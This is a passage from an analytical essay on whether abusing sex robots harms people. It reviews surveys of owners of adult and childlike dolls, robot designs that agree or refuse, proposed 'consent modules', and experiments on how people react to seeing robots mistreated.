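Flattery concludes that supporters of the argument should accept a design principle, "Minimize Sentient Appearance", under which makers should give robots as little appearance of sentience as possible, other things being equal. This goes further than an earlier proposal by Margaret Boden and colleagues, who wanted a robot's mechanical nature to be transparent so that nobody would be deceived. A panel showing the circuits might satisfy Boden but not Flattery, because a user who knows what the robot is may still react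 to its cries. He allows exceptions where a lifelike robot does enough good, for example in health care.

The principle is especially demanding for sex robots, since a lifelike appearance is much of what the customer pays for. It also conflicts with Danaher's proposal to improve the robots' symbolism by making them more like ordinary women. According to the Kantian argument, mistreating a robot is riskier the more realistic it is. The proposal could therefore achieve both better symbolism and less risk only if owners also treated the more realistic robots better.

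### What have surveys of doll owners found?

Flattery knew of no study showing that mistreating robots makes people treat other humans worse. Few people own sex robots, so researchers have mostly surveyed sex doll owners. These surveys compare owners with non-owners, or one kind of owner with another. They do not compare people who abuse a doll with people who treat it gently, so they test premise 1 only indirectly.

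The best-known result comes from a German survey of 217 doll users by Jeanne Desbuleux and Johannes Fuss. Dolan (2022) reported in *Researchers “astonished” by the number of individuals who consider sex dolls* that the users were about 43 years old on average and that 92% were men. Roughly half regarded the doll as an ideal partner or a temporary substitute for one, and the rest used it only as a sex toy. The questionnaire measured how humanlike they found the doll, how much they saw women as objects and how hostile they were to women. It included the statement "The first thing I notice about a woman is her body".

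Users who treated the doll as a partner were moderately more hostile to women than those who treated it as a toy. Within the partner group, users who attributed more human traits to the doll were slightly more likely to agree with hostile and objectifying statements. The researchers found no such link among those who used the doll as a toy.

This fits Kant's argument badly, though many people have taken it as support for the fear that humanlike machines corrupt their users. On Kant's argument, the harm would come from treating a humanlike thing cruelly, but the more hostile users here were also more likely to say they were in love with their dolls. If the dolls contributed to the hostility, they probably did so in some other way. For example, a man used to a companion that never disagrees might come to find women demanding. That would support Gutiu's complaint about the partner who always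 says yes more than any worry about violence.

Desbuleux and Fuss also asked users how the doll had changed their image of women. According to Dolan, about 70% reported no change, 6% a change for the better and 2.3% a change for the worse, while nearly 10% said they had become less interested in women. DocCheck, a German medical site, reported that almost 24% described some change in their behaviour towards women and that nearly 9% gave sexist or objectifying answers. The men who lived with a doll as a partner tended to feel more independent of women. These changes don't necessarily endanger anyone, since a man who has lost interest in women may leave them alone. But a man who has become more contemptuous of women may not notice, so his own account is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

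*Exploring the psychological characteristics and risk-related cognitions of individuals who own sex dolls* (Harper, Lievesley and Wanless, 2022) compared 158 male owners of adult dolls with 135 men who owned none. The men read five scenarios of rape, sexual assault or harassment and imagined themselves as the perpetrator. They then rated how aroused they would be, whether they would do the same and how much they would enjoy it. On a scale from 1 to 7, owners averaged 1.74 and non-owners 1.82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups reported similar levels of fantasy about coercive sex.

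Their attitudes differed more. Owners were somewhat more likely to see women as sex objects, to feel entitled to sex and to think of women as unknowable, a belief the researchers measured with statements such as "Most women cannot be trusted". The gaps were only about 0.15 to 0.25 points on five-point scales, but earlier research has linked such beliefs to sexual offending.

The study's abstract reports a more favourable result, that doll owners scored lower on willingness to be sexually aggressive. This result comes from a regression that, in effect, compares owners with non-owners who have similar attitudes and personalities. In that comparison, each extra point on the aggression scale was associated with about half the odds of owning a doll. The difference between the two groups' simple averages was too small to be statistically significant.

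That adjustment could hide the harm that critics fear. Suppose a doll makes its owner feel more entitled to sex, and this entitlement makes him more aggressive. A researcher who compares him only with equally entitled men will miss the effect. Similarly, smoking would look much safer if doctors compared smokers only with non-smokers whose lungs were just as damaged. The regression therefore cannot show that dolls make men less dangerous.

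### Why can't the surveys separate cause from selection?

All these surveys questioned people only once, after the owners had bought their dolls. If owners are more hostile to women, the dolls may have made them so, but hostile men may also be more likely to buy dolls. Something else, such as a bitter divorce, may have led to both the hostility and the purchase. In the comparison by Harper and colleagues, 20% of owners were separated or divorced, against 3% of non-owners.

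Interviews give some support to the idea that the hostility came first. Culture Reframed, an advocacy group, summarised a study of nine male owners, many of whom had a history of poor or broken relationships that had led them to see women as hostile and hard to understand. But nine men are too few to establish a pattern, and attitudes they acquired later may have affected how they described those relationships.

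Selection can also hide a harmful effect. Suppose the owners in the British study would have averaged 1.5 on the aggression scale without their dolls, and the dolls raised that average to 1.74. The owners would still have scored slightly below the non-owners, and the survey results would be the same. Selection could equally hide a protective effect if the owners had started with higher scores.

How researchers recruit owners adds to the problem. Harper and colleagues found theirs through online forums, with an advertisement saying the survey would examine whether social beliefs about doll owners were accurate. Men who felt unfairly suspected had reason to take part and to give reassuring answers. The non-owners came from a paid research panel and had less at stake. Most of the owners lived in the United States and most of the non-owners in the United Kingdom, so the groups differed in more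 than doll ownership. The researchers acknowledge that men may have concealed their attitudes and that the results cannot establish causes.

In a study summarised by the blog Sex and Psychology, male doll owners recognised that consent matters between people but saw no need to negotiate it with a doll. They are right about the doll, and Sweeney would expect their answer. But Darling and Flattery are concerned that a man's habits may change while his stated principles stay the same, and an interview about his principles will not detect that change.

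### Do violent games and pornography offer better evidence?

Because there is so little direct evidence, both sides turn to older research on violent games and pornography. In a 2020 resolution, the American Psychological Association said that research had shown a link between violent games and more aggressive behaviour, feelings and thoughts, as well as less empathy and helpfulness. Flattery notes that a 2019 study by Dowsett and Jackson found no link with aggression, and that nobody had conclusively shown that games cause real-world violence. He adds that experimenters could hardly show it, because no ethics committee would let them train people on violent games and then give them an opportunity to assault someone.

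The research on pornography was also mixed. Harper and colleagues cite reviews by Ferguson and Hartley, the latest from 2022, which point out that sexual violence fell in many Western societies as pornography use rose. Harper and colleagues infer that pornography has no direct effect on a society's rate of sexual violence. That doesn't follow, because other changes may have reduced sexual violence over the same period. Similarly, road deaths in many rich countries have fallen over the past half-century because other things became safer, even though there are more cars and cars still kill people.

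Studies of individuals can be more informative. Harper and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which Williams and others found that using pornography for sexual fantasy was linked to deviant sexual behaviour only among people who scored high on a measure of psychopathy. If robots worked the same way, most users might be unaffected while a few became more dangerous, and an average over all users would hide the change in those few.

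It is uncertain how much of this applies to robots. Flattery thinks a robot's physical presence probably makes it more affecting than a character on a screen. A user who hits a robot also makes the movements he would make against a person, whereas a player only presses buttons. But most machines sold as sex robots in late 2026 can move little more than the head, while characters in games can run, plead and bleed. Pornography usually shows real people, so its viewers may learn something about people that a robot's user does not. The analogy with games will become stronger if robots come to react as convincingly as game characters do, but for now it could lead us to overestimate or underestimate the effect of abusing robots.

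Flattery thinks cruelty to animals is a closer comparison than games, because animals have bodies and react when someone hurts them. People who are violent to animals are also more often violent to people, and he finds significant support for this connection in a 2014 review by Gullone. Sweeney objects that the research does not show which causes which. Flattery accepts this and adds that a lack of empathy probably explains both kinds of violence in some people, but he thinks abusing animals is likely to make that lack worse. Animals also differ from robots in that someone who tortures a dog normally knows that it suffers. The comparison applies to robots only if this knowledge makes little difference to the torturer's habits, which Sweeney denies.

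### Does the robot replace a victim or prepare for one?

Defenders of sex robots sometimes claim that abusing a robot makes people safer because a man who would otherwise attack a person uses the robot instead. This is the substitution hypothesis. The escalation hypothesis is that using the robot makes an attack more likely. Harper and colleagues describe versions of both and add the possibility that dolls have neither effect and simply meet sexual or emotional needs.

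Supporters of substitution usually appeal to catharsis, the idea that acting out a desire harmlessly reduces the pressure to act on it harmfully. This works only if the robot satisfies the desire. If a man wants sexual release and has no partner, a machine may be enough. But if he wants power over someone who is really afraid, the robot may leave him dissatisfied because he knows it is not afraid.

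Escalation could happen in several ways. Orgasm might reinforce the fantasy a user has just acted out. He might grow used to the robot and need something more extreme to get the same satisfaction. Or a machine available on demand might strengthen beliefs that make offending easier, such as the belief that an aroused man is entitled to sex. Harper and colleagues draw on a model by the psychologist Michael Seto, in which a sexual motive leads to an offence only when something else makes it easier to act, such as drunkenness or an antisocial personality. On this model, the same robot could raise the risk of offending for some owners but not others.

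Their own results offer little support for the claim that dolls substitute for assault among more dangerous men. Among men who largely rejected the idea that the male sex drive is uncontrollable, doll owners were less inclined to sexual aggression than non-owners. Men who accepted the idea most strongly were more inclined to aggression, and among them owners and non-owners did not differ. If dolls kept dangerous men from attacking people, one would expect the benefit to appear in this group.

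Both hypotheses could be true, but of different people. Suppose that among 1,000 men who own robots, five don't commit rape because they have a robot, and five others do only because using one encouraged them. Even a perfect survey would find no overall effect, because the number of rapists would be the same as without robots. But the victims would be different people, and those attacked because of the robots would have a serious complaint.

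### What is known about childlike dolls?

The dispute is most serious when the doll is made to look like a child. Some professionals have suggested that such dolls could keep people who are sexually attracted to children from abusing them, while others fear that the dolls encourage abuse. In 2019 Brown and Shelling, writing for the Australian Institute of Criminology, found no empirical evidence that the dolls prevent abuse, encourage it or have any therapeutic benefit. But they thought it "reasonable to assume" that the dolls could make abuse more likely by desensitising users to the harm it does.

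In *Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls* (2022), Harper and Lievesley objected that this promoted one side of a debate in which neither side had data. They surveyed 85 men who owned a childlike doll and 120 men who were attracted to children but owned no doll, all of whom had volunteered through online forums. They believed it was the first empirical study of such owners.

Only 38 owners and 41 non-owners completed the questions about hypothetical abuse. On a scale from 1 to 7, owners reported less arousal than non-owners and a lower intention to act, averaging 1.42 against 2.05 for intention. The difference in intention was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for age, and at one point in their discussion they state that the groups did not differ in intention. In a regression, owners anticipated more enjoyment of abuse than non-owners but less arousal.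 The regression also produced some odds ratios in the thousands, which usually means that a model has too many variables for too few people, so it is not reliable evidence for either side.

The researchers also asked about real offences. Of those who answered, about 20% of owners and 16% of non-owners admitted sexual contact with someone under 16 since turning 18. About 49% of owners and 62% of non-owners admitted obtaining or viewing indecent images of children. Neither difference was statistically significant. But there were so few respondents that the true rate of contact offences among owners could be more than ten percentage points higher than among non-owners, or several points lower. The questions also covered the men's whole adult lives, so some owners may have offended before they bought a doll.

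A brief from Nottingham Trent University, where both researchers work, reports no evidence that owning a childlike doll increases the risk of offending. That is accurate, but the survey was small and did not ask whether the offence or the doll came first, so it could have missed a real increase or decrease in abuse.

The most direct support for substitution comes from users' own accounts. In another online survey, 224 doll users reported less sexual activity of other kinds, such as watching pornography or visiting sex workers, since acquiring a doll. Those attracted to children reported a larger fall in compulsive sexual behaviour than those attracted to adults, and more often described acting out illegal fantasies with the doll and losing interest in intimacy with real children. These accounts would matter a great deal if true, but men who want the dolls to remain legal have an obvious reason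 to give them, and anyone whose offending became worse has an obvious reason to stay silent. When Harper and Lievesley invited owners to name purposes other than sex and emotional closeness, only one of the 85 mentioned preventing an offence.

Police cases have the opposite bias, because the police learn only about the owners they investigate. Harper and colleagues note that people prosecuted for importing childlike dolls often also possess images of child abuse. Some owners are therefore also offenders, but these cases don't show what proportion are, or whether the doll or the images came first.

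### What study could decide?

A randomized trial could in principle test whether abusing robots substitutes for harming people or escalates to it. Researchers would recruit men who wanted a robot, give robots to a randomly chosen half and record who later harmed someone. The two groups would differ only by chance before the robots arrived, which would remove the problem of selection. Similar trials, in which the comparison group received a placebo, showed that nicotine patches help smokers quit.

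Few ethics committees would approve such a trial for men at risk of offending, and probably none would approve one using childlike dolls. If abusing robots does lead to attacks on people, the researchers would be helping to cause the attacks they were counting. They would have to intervene if a participant became more dangerous, and then they could no longer measure the effect of the robot alone.

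The trial would also have to be very large, because serious offences are rare. If, for illustration, 1% of the men without a robot and 1.5% of those with one committed a serious offence within five years, researchers would need about 7,700 men in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that 50% increase. Finding that many would be hard because so few people own anything more advanced than a doll.

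Harper and Lievesley recommend following owners over time instead. Researchers would question buyers before the doll arrived and again at regular intervals, which would show whether owners already differed from other men or changed afterwards. This would be much better than another single survey, but it would not fully remove the selection problem, since a man might buy a doll when his life was already getting worse. For childlike dolls, Harper and Lievesley expect it to be hard to recruit buyers at the point of sale because buying one is usually illegal.

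Such studies would also need to record what people own and what they do with it. Harper and Lievesley did not define "doll", so the owners they studied might have had anything from an inflatable figure to a robot, and they did not ask how childlike the dolls looked. *A methodological reckoning for the empirical study* of sex dolls and robots lists terminology, sampling, research ethics and the stigma surrounding owners among the field's main difficulties. To test Kant's claim, researchers would have to separate owners who simulate violence from those who do not, and few who simulate it are likely to volunteer.

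A more modest experiment could test premise 1 without sex or serious violence. Researchers could lend lifelike household robots to ordinary adults for two months and ask half of them, chosen at random, to insult the robot whenever it made a mistake. Afterwards they could observe how patiently both groups treated a clumsy human assistant. If the group that insulted robots became ruder to people, Darling and Flattery would have the kind of evidence they now lack, though it would be only weak evidence that abusing robots leads to rape.

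To learn whether abusing robots makes users more likely to commit rape, researchers need to know what users later do, and users have strong reasons not to admit to rape. An anonymous survey makes confession safer, but researchers cannot then check the answers against police records. If they ask for names, the men with the most to hide are the least likely to take part.

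## Should robots be built to refuse?

Engineers have to decide how a sex robot will behave, including whether it can ever say no, long before anyone could finish such studies. Sparrow argues that both answers cause trouble. If a robot modelled on a woman can refuse, some owners will carry on regardless, acting out a rape. If it can't refuse, it represents a woman who is always available for sex, and the belief that women are always available helps people excuse rape.

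Sparrow is most critical of robots designed to refuse so that owners can enjoy overriding the refusal. He thinks engineers must not make a product that raises the risk of rape when customers use it as intended, even if the customers are responsible for their actions. But he would condemn the design even if it did not affect the number of rapes. An owner may act on impulse, but a company needs a team, a budget and a long period of deliberate work to make a robot that protests convincingly. Sparrow concludes that making the robot expresses far more contempt for women than using it does, and would do so even if no customer ever tried the feature.

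A robot might also refuse even if nobody designed it to. For example, a maker might give it a large vocabulary to improve its conversation and then find that it sometimes turns its owner down. Sparrow accepts that this maker is less clearly to blame for what owners do next, but he thinks the misuse is so predictable that the maker must still guard against it. Companies that sell drain cleaner accept a similar duty when they fit childproof caps. But a childproof cap has little downside, while removing the robot's ability to refuse turns it into the woman who is always available.

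### How much depends on silence?

Sparrow objects both to a robot that says no and to one that always says yes. Neither objection depends on what silence represents, because both robots speak. He needs a view about silence only for robots and dolls that neither agree nor refuse. On his idealised account, silence represents a lack of consent, so sex with a silent robot represents rape. On the majority account, silence represents willingness, so the robot represents a woman who is never unwilling, and the complaint about availability applies instead. Sparrow's view of silence therefore mainly affects which objection applies to a silent robot, rather than whether any does.

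The complaint about availability is less convincing when applied to a single robot than to the whole market. A film about a wife who always forgives her husband does not imply that all wives do, and a robot that always agrees represents, at most, one woman who always agrees. But if nearly every sex robot on sale looks like a woman and none can refuse, buyers may reasonably see a message about women in general. Makers could weaken that message by selling robots with more varied behaviour, but some of those robots would have to be able to refuse, and their owners could then override those refusals.

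### What have makers tried?

Talking sex robots have usually been agreeable. Ms. Magazine's *What Happens When Sex Dolls Can Talk?* (2024) reported that RealDoll's talking dolls never argue, complain or disagree with the user. Matt McMullen, who then ran the brand, had said that the "talkative" trait could be "dialed down to zero".

An owner can still simulate rape with a robot that does whatever he wants, because it will imitate a refusal if he wants one. According to Mare's *Why smart sex robots are far from harmless*, robots with artificial intelligence play along with their users' fantasies, including violent ones.

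Peeters and Haselager also object to robots that always please, but their concern is the user's habits rather than what the robot represents. David Levy imagined a robot that would monitor its owner's affection and change its behaviour whenever that affection fell. Peeters and Haselager compare this to a perfect gambling machine that keeps adjusting its rules to suit the player. They ask why someone used to such a partner would be content with a human being, who has needs of her own.

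Some designs make the robot's agreement conditional. In a phone app from RealDoll's sister company, users must have a conversation with a character called Harmony before Harmony agrees to sex. Culture Reframed's *Reprogramming consent* described this conversation as effectively a game. The group was summarising a study of an online forum for Harmony's users, and said the study had found harmful repercussions in real life. Forum posts can show how users talk about the game, but they are poor evidence of how those users treat their partners.

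The Swaddle's *We Will Soon Have Sentient Sex Robots* described a similar plan by a Californian group called UNICULT, which tried to raise money for a robot brothel. Customers would have talked to a robot through an app until they had earned enough points, after which the robot would always have agreed to sex. The Swaddle called this an "illusion of choice". The plan also misrepresents consent among people, since a woman who has enjoyed talking to a man all evening does not owe him sex. A man who thinks he has earned it may feel cheated when she refuses.

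Fullerton reported in October 2026 that RealDoll's next robots won't have sex until the user has learned about consent. Sue Ennis, the brand's president, claimed only that some of them would be able to give spoken lessons. The user could at least learn something true from a lesson, whereas from points he learns only how to collect them. But only the robot's head moves, so it can refuse in words but can't stop him. The dozen owners now trying the robots may find out whether the lessons run smoothly, but without a comparison group, the trial can't show whether the lessons change how anyone treats a partner. Ennis also said that RealDoll does not read users' conversations and that everything stays on their own devices. This protects their privacy, but it also means the company will have no record of how often owners ignored a refusal.

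According to The Swaddle, Samantha, a robot made by Sergi Santos, can say no and enter an unresponsive "dummy mode" if someone touches it aggressively or if it is "bored" or "tired". As with Roxxxy, this is what the robot is supposed to do, and The Swaddle cited no test of it. The article also pointed out that the owner can still continue. If he does, the scene arguably becomes worse, because the robot now represents a woman who has refused and then lost consciousness.

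Peeters and Haselager briefly suggest a stricter version, a "complete close-and-shutdown" routine. If the robot closed its body as well as switching off, its owner could not simply carry on, but he might still enjoy provoking the refusal or attack the machine in some other way.

The table compares the designs, assuming that the robot looks like a woman.

| Design | Example | Can the user override a refusal? | Does it represent a woman who is always available? | What might it teach him? |
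|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | RealDoll's earlier talking dolls | There is none, unless he asks the robot to imitate one | Yes | That he never has to consider a partner's wishes |
| Says nothing | An ordinary sex doll | There is none, but its silence may represent a lack of consent | Yes, if people take silence for willingness | That silence is enough |
| Refuses but can be overridden | RealDoll's 2026 robots before the lesson, as described | Yes | No, unless passing the lesson guarantees a yes | To stop, or to ignore a refusal |
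| Refuses and shuts down | Samantha, as described | Yes, unless its body also closes | No | That a refusal ends the encounter, or that it can be ignored once the robot goes limp |

### Could a robot teach people to seek consent?

Peeters and Haselager think a robot that can refuse might improve its user. They propose a "consent module", which would start a conversation about what the user and the robot were going to do. The robot would sometimes say no and end the encounter, so the user would have to practise asking, listening and stopping.

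Peeters and Haselager base the proposal on Aristotle's account of virtue. A virtue is an excellent and stable character trait that usually lies between two faults, as courage lies between recklessness and cowardice. People acquire it through practice and good examples, so someone who repeatedly acts with compassion may become compassionate. For Peeters and Haselager, a compassionate person is open to others and cares about them, but also pays attention to her own needs and feelings. Compassion therefore lies between caring only about oneself and caring only about somebody else. They think that if using robots can make people worse, as Sparrow fears, it may also be able to make them better.

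Sex education offers little practice of this kind. People often show willingness without words, and their partners can misread them. Many also believe that talking about consent makes sex less likely. A teacher can tell students to ask anyway, but a robot would let them practice asking, and it would not suffer if they did it badly.

Peeters and Haselager would begin with patients with narcissistic personality disorder who are already in treatment, since signs of the disorder include exploiting other people and lacking empathy. Psychiatrists, psychologists and sexologists would help design the robot and supervise its use. Engineers could train it on recordings of compassionate people responding to inappropriate behaviour. Peeters and Haselager warn that patients might become better at manipulating people, and they admit they have no solution if a user ignores the robot's refusal. That is a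 main reason they want to test the robot under supervision.

Peeters and Haselager disagree with Sparrow less than it first appears. Sparrow denies that kindness to a robot is enough to make anyone kind, but he accepts that practising good behaviour with robots might lead people to treat animals and other people better. Peeters and Haselager's argument requires only the second claim, which researchers could test.

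So far the evidence is indirect. Peeters and Haselager cite two experiments from the laboratory of Nicholas Christakis, who studies social networks. In one, people worked online in groups that secretly included software agents programmed to make occasional mistakes. Those who worked directly with the agents became more flexible in finding solutions that helped the group. In the other, people talked and laughed together more when their robot teammate apologised for its mistakes. Both experiments suggest that a machine can change how people treat one another while they work with it. Neither shows that the change would last, or that it would affect a man who has just been refused sex.

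A better test would randomly assign patients to practise with the robot or rehearse the same conversations with a therapist. Months later, researchers could ask the patients' partners, in private and with their agreement, whether they felt free to refuse and what happened when they did. If both groups improved equally, there would be no reason to use the robot. If the patients who used it became better at getting their partners to agree but no better at accepting refusal, the treatment would have failed.

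In *The Ethical Design of Sex Robots*, Mizrak (2024) defends a consent module for a different reason: it could reduce the robots' contribution to a culture that excuses rape. Mizrak thinks virtue ethics focuses too much on the individual user to settle what society should do. On this view, the module could be worthwhile if it reduced harm to women, even if it improved nobody's character. That reduction in harm would also need evidence, especially since some users might find the robot's refusals appealing.

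### Is the user only learning to operate a device?

An obvious objection to the consent module is that a man who learns to get a programmed yes has only learned to operate a device. He asks the robot's permission to get access, just as he types a password into his phone.

People learn useful skills from devices, however. Pilots practise landings in simulators, and nurses practise resuscitation on dummies. Seeking consent also involves skills, such as asking plainly, noticing hesitation and stopping at once. A shy student who doesn't know how to raise the subject might benefit from saying the words aloud, even to a machine.

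But a considerate man asks because he wants to know whether his partner is willing. When he asks a robot, he can only find out how the software will respond. If he practises the skill without coming to care about the answer, he may just become better at manipulating people. Aristotle thought practice alone was not enough, because a virtuous person also chooses the right act for its own sake. Defenders of the module can reply that children say "thank you" long before they feel grateful, and most of them eventually mean it. But children usually say it to people who are pleased to hear it or hurt when they forget. A robot is neither pleased nor hurt, so a therapist would have to help the patient see why the answer matters.

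The rule for when a robot refuses also matters. Peeters and Haselager suggest that it might refuse when its user lacks "meaningful human control", roughly the ability to understand and act on good reasons, or when complying would cause him to lose it. They compare this to a robot that serves beer but stops when its owner is dangerously drunk. A sex robot might look for signs such as the user speaking harshly, not letting it take its turn in conversation or ignoring its signals of non-interest.

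This rule may be useful for protecting a patient from himself, but it's a poor model of sexual refusal. A woman may turn down a sober, courteous man because she doesn't want sex. If a robot refuses only when its user behaves badly, he may learn that good behaviour earns him a yes, a mistake that UNICULT's points also encouraged. Samantha is a better model in this respect, if it really does refuse because it is "tired" or "bored", since it can then refuse a user who has done nothing wrong.

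Teaching people to accept a refusal would be more useful than teaching them to obtain consent, but it is also hard to do safely. A robot that closed and shut down at the first refusal would prevent its user from overriding the refusal, but would give him no practice in choosing to stop. To give him that practice, the maker has to make it possible for him to carry on, and at home some users will. A therapist could intervene in a clinic, but a patient who stops while a therapist is watching may not stop when he is alone with a partner.

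### Does any design escape every objection?

None of the four designs avoids the objections if the robot closely resembles a woman. Sparrow thinks there may be "no ethical way to design sexbots modelled on women", though he would weigh the objections against benefits such as giving pleasure to people who cannot find a partner.

Sparrow suggests avoiding the problem by making robots look so much like machines that sex with them represents only sex with a robot. Such a robot could always agree without implying anything about women. But looking like a machine would not be enough, because he also accepts that a robot can represent a person through its speech and movements. A chrome figure that pleaded in a woman's voice could still represent a woman. The maker would also have to give it a machine's voice and manner, which would make it much more like an ordinary sex toy. Many customers would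 no longer want it, and it would probably offer less of the companionship that Jecker hopes older people will find in robots. RealDoll is instead making its products more humanlike, with heads that blink and software that remembers earlier conversations.

Someone who thinks the act is wrong because of what it represents should therefore prefer the machine-like robot. If makers insist on a realistic one, the least bad choice may be a robot that can say no for any reason and can't be used once it has. Someone who cares only about later harm to people has less reason to be confident about any design. Flattery's argument supports making robots seem less sentient, while Peeters and Haselager hope that a lifelike robot could do some good in therapy, but no one has tested either view directly. Someone who thinks an act without a victim cannot be wrong can leave the choice to the customer, provided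 that the robot does not make him more dangerous.

If the wrong lies in what the user enjoys, changing the robot can only partly prevent it. A man might use the plainest machine while imagining a woman who begs him to stop. On Sparrow's account, his act would not represent her rape, because other people would see only a man with a machine. But he would enjoy the same thing as the owner of a realistic robot, and engineers could not prevent that.

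## Why do many people reject the claim that the abuse is harmless?

Most people who see someone attack a robot know that it is a machine, yet many of them object. Viewers felt sorry for Spot, the robot that a man kicked in the Boston Dynamics video. *Westworld, ethics and maltreating robots* (Gavaghan and King, 2020) points out that Spot has no head and doesn't look much like an animal. In August 2015, somebody in Philadelphia tore apart hitchBOT, a talking robot that Canadian researchers had sent across the United States to see whether strangers would give it lifts. Many people responded with condolences.

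Ten years later, an attack on a robot led to a lawsuit. Rizzbot, a humanoid robot in a cowboy hat, became popular through videos of its encounters with people. On 16 September 2025 it appeared on a livestream by the influencer Darren Watkins Jr., known as IShowSpeed. According to Asia Business Daily's *Influencer Sued for $1 Million After Assaulting Robot Influencer*, the two traded insults, Rizzbot made an obscene gesture and would not apologise, and Watkins punched it in the face and choked it. FOX 7 Austin's *Rizzbot vs IShowspeed* reported that the company behind the robot was suing him for damages. IBTimes UK's *iShowSpeed Rizzbot Scandal Explained* reported that the police were investigating.

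Viewers who found the choking of Rizzbot ugly were probably not thinking about the cost of repairs, although a claim for damages treats the robot as a broken machine. Choking is something people do to each other, and it is an odd way to break a machine because machines don't breathe.

Some viewers also attribute motives to robots. *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store* (Ameesha S, 2026) describes a video in which a humanoid robot appeared to kick a man who had pushed it. Some people said the robot was defending itself, while others wondered whether someone was operating it remotely.

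### Who gets angry, and about what?

Online comments are poor evidence of how common these reactions are, because they come from people who feel strongly enough to write them. Fan Yang and colleagues measured the reactions in an experiment, which they reported in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Both papers describe 201 people with the same average age, numbers of men and women, and average anger. They almost certainly analyse the same participants, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

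Each participant watched one of three videos, about 35 seconds long, that the researchers had found online. In one, a person tears the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In the other two, people laugh as they kick and push a two-legged robot or a humanoid one, which stumbles and falls. They then rated their feelings and answered open questions about the video. Meanwhile, software analysed participants' faces through their webcams and counted angry expressions that lasted less than a second.

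| Average per viewer | Spider-like robot | Two-legged robot | Humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| How humanlike the robot seemed | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry expressions | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Viewers of the two-legged and humanoid robots reported clearly more anger than viewers of the spider-like one, and were more willing to accept the robot as a friend. The difference in guilt between viewers of the humanoid and spider-like robots could be due to chance. The type of robot accounted for about 8% of the variation in anger, so people who watched the same video still differed a great deal in how angry they felt.

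The two-legged robot also seemed the eeriest, but this did not make viewers less protective of it. Yang and colleagues had wondered whether it would, because of the "uncanny valley", the unease many people feel at things that look almost human. This robot drew the most expressions of anger, but the average was 0.42 per viewer, so fewer than half of its viewers can have shown any.

People's reasons varied with the robot. Those who saw the spider-like robot mostly discussed a machine and its owner. One supposed that the person was testing it, and another answered, "Robots already have protection. It's called 'property law'." Some felt sorry for it but were embarrassed by the feeling. One wrote, "I did irrationally feel bad for it." Those who saw the two-legged robot more often discussed the people kicking it. One called the treatment "a bad reflection on the people kicking it around". Viewers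 of the humanoid compared it to a child or an animal, though one objected that a toaster is "still a toaster" even if it looks like a human being.

In their 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues also measured participants' moral outlook, using a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which distinguishes concern for care and fairness from concern for loyalty, authority and purity. They divided participants into two groups by how strongly they prioritised care and fairness. Among viewers of the two more humanlike robots, both groups criticised the attackers' character, but the group that prioritised care and fairness did so more angrily and wrote more about what robots might become. The researchers conclude that a robot's humanlikeness determines whether people care about it, while people's moral outlook shapes how they reason. But moral outlook did not significantly change the effect of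 which robot people saw on any measure, so this conclusion depends on the researchers' interpretation of the written answers, not on their statistics.

A more serious problem is that the videos differ in more than the robots. In the two that made people angriest, the attackers laugh. In the third, someone methodically takes a machine apart, which could easily look like a test. Viewers may have reacted to bullying rather than to a humanlike body. Researchers could check this by filming the same humanoid receiving the same kicks, once from laughing friends and once from an engineer taking notes.

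Separate evidence suggests that the robot's body matters. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, showed 1,163 Americans descriptions of two artificial beings at a time and asked which one it would be more wrong to harm. The descriptions varied in up to seven of eleven features. All eleven made harm seem worse, and the largest effects came from a humanlike body and from prosocial behaviour, such as cooperating with people and recognising their emotions. Because participants had to choose one being in each pair, the results show which being they thought it was more wrong to harm, but not whether they thought harming either was seriously wrong.

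### Does sex change the reaction?

Anastasiia Grigoreva, Joshua Rottman and Arber Tasimi studied sexual abuse of robots, which the videos did not show, in four experiments with written scenarios. Kara-Yakoubian (2024) summarised the experiments in *Victim characteristics sway moral views on sexual assault of sex robots*. In the first two, with 790 and 389 participants, people read about an assault on a sex robot. The descriptions presented the robot as having a humanlike ability to think and act, as having humanlike experiences, or as a mechanism. Participants blamed the attacker more, and wanted a heavier punishment, when the robot was described as having either humanlike capacity.

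In the first experiment, this difference was linked to how vulnerable to harm participants thought the robot was and how capable of consent they thought it was. In the second, perceived vulnerability to harm accounted for the whole effect. This suggests that people care more about whether the robot can be harmed than whether it can consent. But participants gave all these ratings after reading about the assault, so some may have condemned it first and then decided that the robot must be vulnerable.

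In the third experiment, 532 people read about an attack on a robot made either for social company or for sex. They blamed the attacker less if the robot was made for sex. In the fourth, 393 people compared assaults on sex robots with assaults on human sex workers. They judged the assaults on humans more harshly, but in both cases they were more lenient if the attacker had paid for sex. Payment made a bigger difference when the victim was a robot. Paying a sex worker does not entitle a man to assault her, so at least some of these judgements look like prejudice.

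Ordinary sex with a robot troubles people much less. In *Moral psychology of sex robots* (2020), Koverola, Drosinou and colleagues asked visitors to Helsinki libraries to read a story set in 2035, in which someone on a business trip pays for sex at a brothel. The workers were either humans or robots that nobody could tell from humans. In both a pilot with 172 people and a main study with 260, readers condemned the customer less when the workers were robots. In the main study, the difference was 0.87 points on a seven-point scale for a married customer's action, but only about 0.25 for a single customer's. Readers' average condemnation of a single customer who paid for sex with a robot was about 2.5, well below the middle of the scale.

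The study also measured disgust, and readers who were easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned the customer more, whether the worker was a robot or a human. Readers who were easily disgusted by germs and dirt were harsher only on married customers who had sex with human workers. So the study gives little sign of a special revulsion at machines. But its readers were volunteers from one liberal city, and nobody in the story mistreated the robot. The results show only that many people who would condemn simulated rape may have no strong objection to sex robots as such.

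### What might explain the condemnation?

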